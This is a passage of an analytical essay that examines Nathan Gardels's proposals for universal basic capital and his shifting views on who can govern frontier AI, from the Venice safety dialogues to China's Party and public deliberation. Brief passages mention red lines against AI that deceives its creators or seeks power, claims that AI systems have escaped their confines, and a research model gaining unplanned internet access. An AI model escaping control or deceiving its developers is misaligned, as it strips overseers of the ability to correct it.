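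Advisers to the program have discussed lending the $1,000 instead, interest-free, with repayment after 18 years. At a 7% annual return, the borrower would keep about $2,380 after repaying the loan. Berggruen and Gardels suggest that California could issue bonds to make such loans, and that repayments would replenish the fund. But the repayments would not cover the interest on the bonds, which at 4% would come to $720 for every $1,000 over 18 years.

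### Gardels's levy on Big Tech

The federal deposits cover only children born before 2029. To continue them after that, Gardels proposes that Big Tech companies pay 1% of their market value each year, possibly in shares. He estimates the cost of the accounts at roughly $30 billion a year, which looks about eight times too high. Americans have around 3.6 million babies a year, so $1,000 for each comes to $3.6 billion. A single deposit for every child under eight would cost about $29 billion, so his mistake about eligibility may explain the figure.

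The levy would raise much more than the accounts need. Every $10 trillion of market value would yield $100 billion a year, enough to give each newborn almost $28,000, which would grow to about $94,000 by age 18, a serious start in life. Shared among all American adults, the same $100 billion would be only about $370 each. Someone who invested that much every year for twenty years at 7% would have about $15,000. Those savings would be useful, but they couldn't replace a salary, and they would come too late for a 45-year-old who loses a job next year.

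Gardels would later cut the rate to 0.5% and extend the levy to all businesses worth more than about $5 billion, until each had paid 5% of its equity, which would take ten years. Even if every listed company paid the full 5% and the public shared the proceeds equally, the richest 10% would own about 89% of equities, compared with 93% now. By the founders' account of how wealth compounds, this would do little to change the pattern of ownership.

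He also describes a bolder plan from a brainstorming session with Silicon Valley leaders. Each year, large listed companies would give a sovereign wealth fund shares worth 2% of their value, and adults who vote would get accounts that they had to hold for at least twenty years. After twenty years, the fund would own about a third of those companies if it sold nothing. But the voting condition means the capital would not be universal, and it might violate the federal ban on paying people to vote.

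Gardels dismisses the objection that companies would leave the country. He says firms that have invested so heavily in making the United States dominant in AI will not "bolt" for Europe, which he calls anti-tech, or for China. He is probably right about large companies with American data centers and customers. But he doesn't address companies that could stay private, split up to stay below a threshold, or start abroad. Taking payment in shares helps somewhat, because the public would keep its shares if the company moved later.

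A levy paid in shares also looks a lot like the redistribution that Gardels wants to get beyond. If a company issues new shares worth 1% of its value and gives them to the public, the existing shareholders own about 1% less of it, which costs them the same as a 1% tax on their holdings. Gardels replies that the idea is "not statist, but individualist", because the state only collects the money and passes it into private accounts, so everyone becomes a capitalist. This is a fair answer to anyone who calls it socialism, but it only addresses who receives the assets, and redistribution also depends on who gives them up. UBI goes to private individuals too, and Trammell and Ho count UBC as another way to redistribute.

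Gardels does not apply the labels "redistribution" and "pre-distribution" consistently. In late 2025 he described a plan by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman as redistributive because it would tax companies in shares and pay out the proceeds as income. By June 2026, in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, he was classing Senator Bernie Sanders's tax on AI companies' stock as pre-distribution, although Sanders would also spend the returns on direct payments and public services. Berggruen's 2021 idea of giving citizens shares in new companies from the start fits "pre-distribution" better. Assets still differ from benefits, because people who own shares don't need a new budget every year to keep receiving the income.

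### Catholic teaching on ownership

In May 2025, soon after Leo XIV became pope, Gardels urged him in *How Pope Leo XIV Can Address Distributive Justice* to endorse UBC in an update of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on labor and capital. Leo XIII had defended private property against socialism, condemned the exploitation of workers, and written that the law should "induce as many as possible of the people to become owners".

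That line favors broad ownership, but Leo XIII was thinking of land owned by workers who could support a family on their wages and save a little. UBC is for people whose wages are disappearing. Gardels later quoted the line with the phrase "owners of capital" when recalling a presentation he gave at the Vatican in October 2025, but the words "of capital" do not appear in his earlier quotation of the passage.

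Other Catholics have drawn a different lesson from the encyclical. The media scholar Nathan Schneider, writing in Fortune (2026), traces Spain's Mondragon Corporation to it. Mondragon, founded by a priest, is the world's largest network of worker cooperatives. An earlier piece in Noema argues for a fund diversified across the whole economy rather than employee ownership, because workers with shares in a single company lose everything if it fails. The fund is safer, but people with small stakes in thousands of companies have almost no say in how those companies are run, unlike members of a cooperative.

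Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. Gardels, in *Pope Leo*, wrote that it "articulates the idea of pre-distribution of wealth through universal basic capital". The passages he quotes support only part of that claim. The pope wants growth to be inclusive "from the outset", which broadly fits pre-distribution, but he also calls redistribution "certainly necessary" and asks those with more to pay more tax. None of the quoted passages mentions investment accounts. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026), by contrast, complains that the pope alludes to spreading wealth but "offers no specifics".

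### Political support in 2026

UBC has gained its clearest official backing in California. On May 21, 2026, Newsom signed an executive order directing the state to explore "universal basic capital concepts" along with worker ownership, severance standards and other policies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026). The order does not create any accounts. In June, Newsom called for a national tax on billionaires and a public stake in AI but opposed a billionaire tax on the state ballot, according to CBS News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom proposes federal billionaire tax* (2026).

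Others want some kind of public stake. Gardels reports that Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on leading AI companies, payable in stock. President Trump said there was "something very interesting" about public ownership, and Senator Ted Cruz supported a public fund as long as the government didn't own AI companies directly. OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for national wealth funds. Altman has suggested an annual 2.5% levy, payable in shares, but he now favors "universal basic compute", according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). This would give people access to AI's productive power instead of cash.

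Gardels sees these people as converging, but they disagree about who should have power over the companies. Sanders wants the government to hold voting shares and board seats so that it can block harmful decisions. Gardels wants individuals and families, not the government, to hold the assets, which would leave the public with returns but very little influence.

They also disagree about whether companies' participation should be voluntary. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* warns against co-optation, because soon after Sanders announced his plan, Trump and Altman indicated that the administration was working on a voluntary version. A voluntary gift could be small and its value unclear. Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI*, points out that shares donated by OpenAI would have no agreed market price until the company went public.

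Futurism objects to the whole approach, arguing that workers need health care, food and housing that don't depend on tech companies' quarterly results. Investing across the whole market reduces that risk but can't remove it, and someone who is ill and out of work can't pay for treatment from an account that opens in 2043. Gardels has moved some way toward this view. In the 2025 essay, he and Berggruen dismissed UBI as a handout, but by June 2026 he hoped that Democrats would keep some redistribution to correct existing inequalities and add individual accounts to it.

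## Regulation, international safety rules and competition with China

A levy on Big Tech would do little to stop a company from building something dangerous. Gardels has changed his mind about who could prevent that. In 2024 he put his hopes in scientists. In the summer of 2026 he thought the United States and China were well placed to agree on common rules. By September he was arguing that only China has an authority strong enough to govern the most advanced AI.

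### The Venice statement

The 2024 hope came out of the third meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the Berggruen Institute hosted at its house in Venice. The series brings together leading scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Gardels compared it to the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, which began in 1957, two years after Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet. Gardels credits the conferences with influencing treaties including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

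The scientists in Venice asked governments to set up an international body through which national AI safety authorities could work together. It would ensure that every country took minimum precautions, such as registering models and agreeing on tripwires, the warning signs that would oblige people to act. In time it might enforce these precautions by making access to markets depend on compliance.

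The red lines for developers date from the group's meeting in Beijing earlier that year. They rule out AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power or deceive its creators, and AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Models well short of the lines would need only limited testing. Once a model passed an early-warning threshold, its developer would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the probability of harm is low, and the government could require independent experts to approve it before further training. Monitoring would continue after release because AI systems may behave unexpectedly when they interact with one another.

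The scientists also wanted funds for independent safety research, which would eventually grow to a third of AI research and development. Part of the money would pay for verification methods that let one country check another's claims without learning its secrets, perhaps through mechanisms built into AI chips.

Two years later, at least one developer is openly moving toward a red line. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence*, a survey of Chinese views on AI, that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

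The comparison with Pugwash also gives scientists a bit too much credit. Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend, and the meetings were useful partly because that government listened to them. Gardels stresses that the Venice group is disinterested and knows the technology from the inside, but access to the people in charge may have mattered more. Governments also owned all the nuclear weapons, so a treaty between governments could bind everyone who had them, whereas private companies build most frontier models. Even with these advantages, the test ban came six years after the first Pugwash meeting, which is a very long time given how fast AI changes.

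### Open-weight models and the no-surprise rule

In *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, from July 2026, Gardels starts from the paradox that closed China offers the world open models, while open America mostly sells access to closed ones. He takes most of the argument from Andrew Ng, who cofounded Google Brain and was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu.

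Ng thinks that American closed models are still ahead but that China leads in open-weight models, which countries across Africa and elsewhere are adopting. He expects this to spread Chinese influence much as Hollywood spread American influence. A model's answer about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, for example, will reflect the values of the country where it was made. Software companies that build on Chinese models also become dependent on a Chinese supply chain. Ng says that the White House made American models look risky when it temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, because other governments saw that America could take its AI away from them, which nobody can do with downloaded weights.

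Chinese models are widely used. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that in April 2026 they made up four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. It is less clear that this use brings China influence. Gardels adds that the models spread because they are cheap and people can adapt them to local circumstances. But anyone who can adapt a model can also train it to answer differently about Tiananmen, and the more people change it, the less it will reflect China's values. Most users will probably never bother, so Ng may be right about them, but the models' answers about Tiananmen matter less than his point about the supply chain.

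Gardels asked the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee whether censorship would distort Chinese models. Lee replied that models everywhere reflect local taboos, such as criticism of the Party in China, race and gender in the West, and blasphemy in the Islamic world. That is true, but a Chinese company that defies the Party risks being shut down, a much harsher penalty than the bad publicity a Western company risks by ignoring a taboo.

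Eric Schmidt told *Noema* that he worries more about open models getting into the wrong hands. He wants developers to build in guardrails that "evil people" can't remove. This is hard to do with an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can train it further.

He proposes something more modest for the two governments, a "no-surprise rule" under which a side about to train something completely new at the frontier would have to tell the other. This resembles a 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other of long-range missile launches. But satellites can detect a missile launch, so neither side could easily cheat, whereas a training run happens inside a data center, where a rival may not be able to tell it from ordinary computing. It is also hard to say when a model is completely new, and a country that announces a new method gives its rival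 a reason to hurry. The rule would therefore need the kind of verification that the Venice scientists wanted to fund.

Gardels concludes that the race is "neck and neck", and that the best time to act is when both sides can see they would gain from common guardrails. Nuclear history offers some support for this view. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control in 1946, when only America had the bomb, and the two countries first agreed to limit their strategic weapons in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal. But when two rivals are level, a small secret advance could put either in front, so both have more reason to cheat. And if anybody can download one of the leading models, an agreement between two governments won't cover everyone who has it.

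### Why Gardels thinks China can govern AI

Two months later Gardels had lost most of this optimism. In the title of *Why China Will Rule AI*, published on September 22, 2026, he uses "rule" to mean govern, not win the race. He argues that authority in the West has broken up. Eminent scientists issue warnings and popes write encyclicals, with no effect. Legislators seem "hopelessly clueless", and President Trump calls the worries a "hoax". In his view, no institution can impose control on AI systems that have shown they can escape their confines, so people can only hope that the companies slow down voluntarily.

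In China, by contrast, the Communist Party holds power that is hard for anyone else to get and "nearly impossible ever to lose". Without praising the result, Gardels writes that alignment there means alignment with the Party, which will stop any superintelligent machine that threatens its dominance.

This reverses his 2024 view that scientists had a chance of correcting the course of AI. It is closer to Berggruen's 2021 guess that the Chinese state was better informed about AI. It also abandons the half of the founders' old "middle way" in which China had something to learn from the West too.

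Gardels's main evidence is an article that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published earlier that month. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen listed six major risks, beginning with political security. He wrote that hostile forces use AI to spread rumors cheaply and that American models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber are speeding up the search for weaknesses in software, and he also warned of espionage. These dangers come from people who use AI against China, so the list shows that the Party worries about its enemies, but not that it could control a system that had escaped its makers.

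According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen wanted China to quickly build a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks. The newspaper added that technology was outpacing existing laws, and Gardels makes much the same complaint about Western legislators. The Chinese government is also promoting AI. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, describes its "AI Plus" initiative as a strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life. The government may be slow to restrain AI if it needs the technology to succeed.

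The larger difficulty is that the Party's authority over people is not enough to control an AI system. The Party can replace a company's managers or send the police to a data center, but somebody also has to understand what the system is doing and know how to correct it. The Chinese and Western scientists in Venice agreed that nobody had yet developed the science for this. Strong authority can even get in the way, because people hide bad news from those in power. An engineer who noticed a model behaving strangely might not report it for fear of punishment. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the illness later named Covid-19.

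Gardels has his own reasons to doubt that the Party's power will last. In *A New Governing Ecosystem Is Evolving*, he writes that societies that concentrate wealth and power at the top "ultimately fragment and fail". Perhaps he thinks that advanced AI will arrive before the Party loses power.

### Control in practice

The September argument is also hard to reconcile with the July one. A state can reliably control a model's weights only by stopping their release. Once a Chinese company publishes them, the Party can still govern what people use inside China, where it can shut down an app, but it loses control of the copies. Dissidents abroad could download a Chinese model, retrain it so that its answers no longer favor the Party, and use it to write what Chen fears. Schmidt said in July that he was sure the Chinese shared his concern about this.

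In October 2026 China moved slightly in that direction. AsiaOne, in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, reported that the government had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. But the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Beijing apparently wants both influence and control, and the exemptions suggest that for now it isn't willing to give up much influence.

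The United States is less helpless than Gardels suggests. The best counterexample is in his own July editorial. The White House cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and restored it only after a review. A government that can do this has power over a frontier model, at least while the weights stay on the company's servers. So America's preference for closed models, which Ng sees as a weakness, makes those models easier to govern.

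It is unclear whether the government will use that power. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The Venice scientists had asked for independent audits, among other things, and Gardels had given up on this administration less than three months earlier. But the commitments are voluntary, so they don't provide the authority he says is missing.

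OpenAI's behavior fits Gardels's account better. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Gardels's essay appeared on the third day of the pause. He thought a company stopping itself was about the best the West could hope for.

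The American and Chinese governments have since begun to talk about rules for AI. On November 20, the day after he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, according to jacquesthibs, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's account of the meeting adds little detail. Four days before Trump spoke, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down. These statements are not a treaty, but they are closer to what Gardels hoped for in July than to what he expected in September.

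Gardels (2026), in *The Shenzhen Summit Supplants Yalta*, describes the summit as the symbol of a world in which great powers accommodate one another's spheres of influence and the old rules-based order has gone. He calls Shenzhen the center of gravity of China's AI battle with the United States. When he first went there in 1986 with Jerry Brown, the former governor of California, their hosts proudly showed them a tech hub of nearly empty warehouses where unplugged desktop computers were gathering dust.

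Great powers with spheres of influence can still make deals, as Washington and Moscow did. But an AI agreement of that kind would be between two governments. Unlike the international body that the Venice scientists proposed, it would give no say to African countries that depend on Chinese models.

### Who gains from the warnings

In the September essay Gardels also calls the regulation technology executives ask for "suspect as a ruse to create a cartel". He does not say how far he shares the suspicion, but it is reasonable. Audits and safety cases cost a large company a small part of its budget but might keep a new company out of the market, and a ban on open weights would remove the cheapest competition. By the same reasoning, people should be a little wary when a former head of Google warns them about open-source models, though such a warning can be true even if it is self-serving. The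 scientists in Venice also asked for strict rules, and Gardels trusted them because he thought they had no stake in the outcome.

Companies can also profit from fear of China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology and defense firms used this fear to argue for a larger military role for AI. The Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Palantir and Scale AI pushed for more. A title like "Why China Will Rule AI" could easily help that campaign, even though Gardels is writing about who can restrain AI.

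There are good reasons to doubt the idea that AI is a race with China. Bruce Schneier and James Waldo, whose article is presented in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Can Thrive in Open Societies* (2019), reject the belief that surveillance gives China an advantage in AI. They point out that nuclear weapons did not make one country dominant for a century, although governments did all the research in secret. Asia Society adds that models are quickly becoming interchangeable. Among users of the programming tool Cursor, the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025, so a short lead may not be worth much. Gardels could accept all these arguments about who will build the best AI and still think that open societies are bad at governing it.

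His essay indirectly supports the case for slowing down. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America should slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China does, and China won't. If Gardels is right that the Party will stop any machine that threatens its rule, then China has its own reason to slow down, and America would risk less by going first.

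### Asking the public

In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* (August 14), Gardels argues for a different source of authority, the public. He writes that algorithms turn the public's information into productive capacity, so the public must have a say in how it is used. He compares public deliberation to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which developers use people's judgments to correct a model.

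He takes the history from Macario Schettino, who thinks that every disruptive communication technology eventually repairs the disorder it caused. The printing press, for example, produced the pamphlets that divided Christendom and later the encyclopedia. Schettino also notes that the Reformation took 131 years to settle. That precedent is not very encouraging, because the essay's title includes the phrase "Before It's Too Late", which implies that time is short.

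In Hélène Landemore's detailed plan, AI systems would first ask huge numbers of people what they want the technology to do and never do, which could produce a draft statement within months. People from around the world would then debate the questions online with AI facilitators, and citizens' assemblies in every country would feed into a global assembly that could amend or replace the earlier results. She appeals to company heads for help because each can reach around a billion people, which no government can do. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles from roughly 1,000 Americans, and in some areas it was less biased than the standard version. But a small internal team wrote the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, with advice from the model and a few outside experts.

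Companies would have a conflict of interest in running a consultation on how to restrain them, since they would choose the questions and own the models that summarize the answers. The models may also distort what people tell them. Landemore cites a comparison by The Economist of 25 models with surveys from 88 countries, in which the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, published the day after Gardels's China essay, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly independent of the labs and national governments, and says it could slow development. The assembly would avoid the conflict of interest, but Gardels's complaint about the West would apply to it too, because it could not force companies to obey.

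California has tried something smaller, with government backing, through Engaged California, the state's online platform for public deliberation. Gardels has a stake in its success because the governor's office named him as one of its four principal partners, according to California Local's *Engaged California Aims for ‘Rough Consensus’*. Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026) explains that the state collected answers to a questionnaire from May 7 to July 2, 2026, and then held small group discussions. The governor has ordered agencies to use the findings "to the extent practicable", according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*. That wording gives agencies a lot of discretion, but a global assembly could not count on even that much government commitment.

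The state announced its report on October 13. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants gave the strongest support to holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. One participant wanted companies to test models for bias before releasing them, and another wanted the state to make companies "open up their black box". The participants were volunteers, so other Californians may feel differently. Although the questionnaire was about work, none of the three leading themes was jobs or a share in AI wealth, so participants seem to have cared more about restraining AI companies than about owning them.
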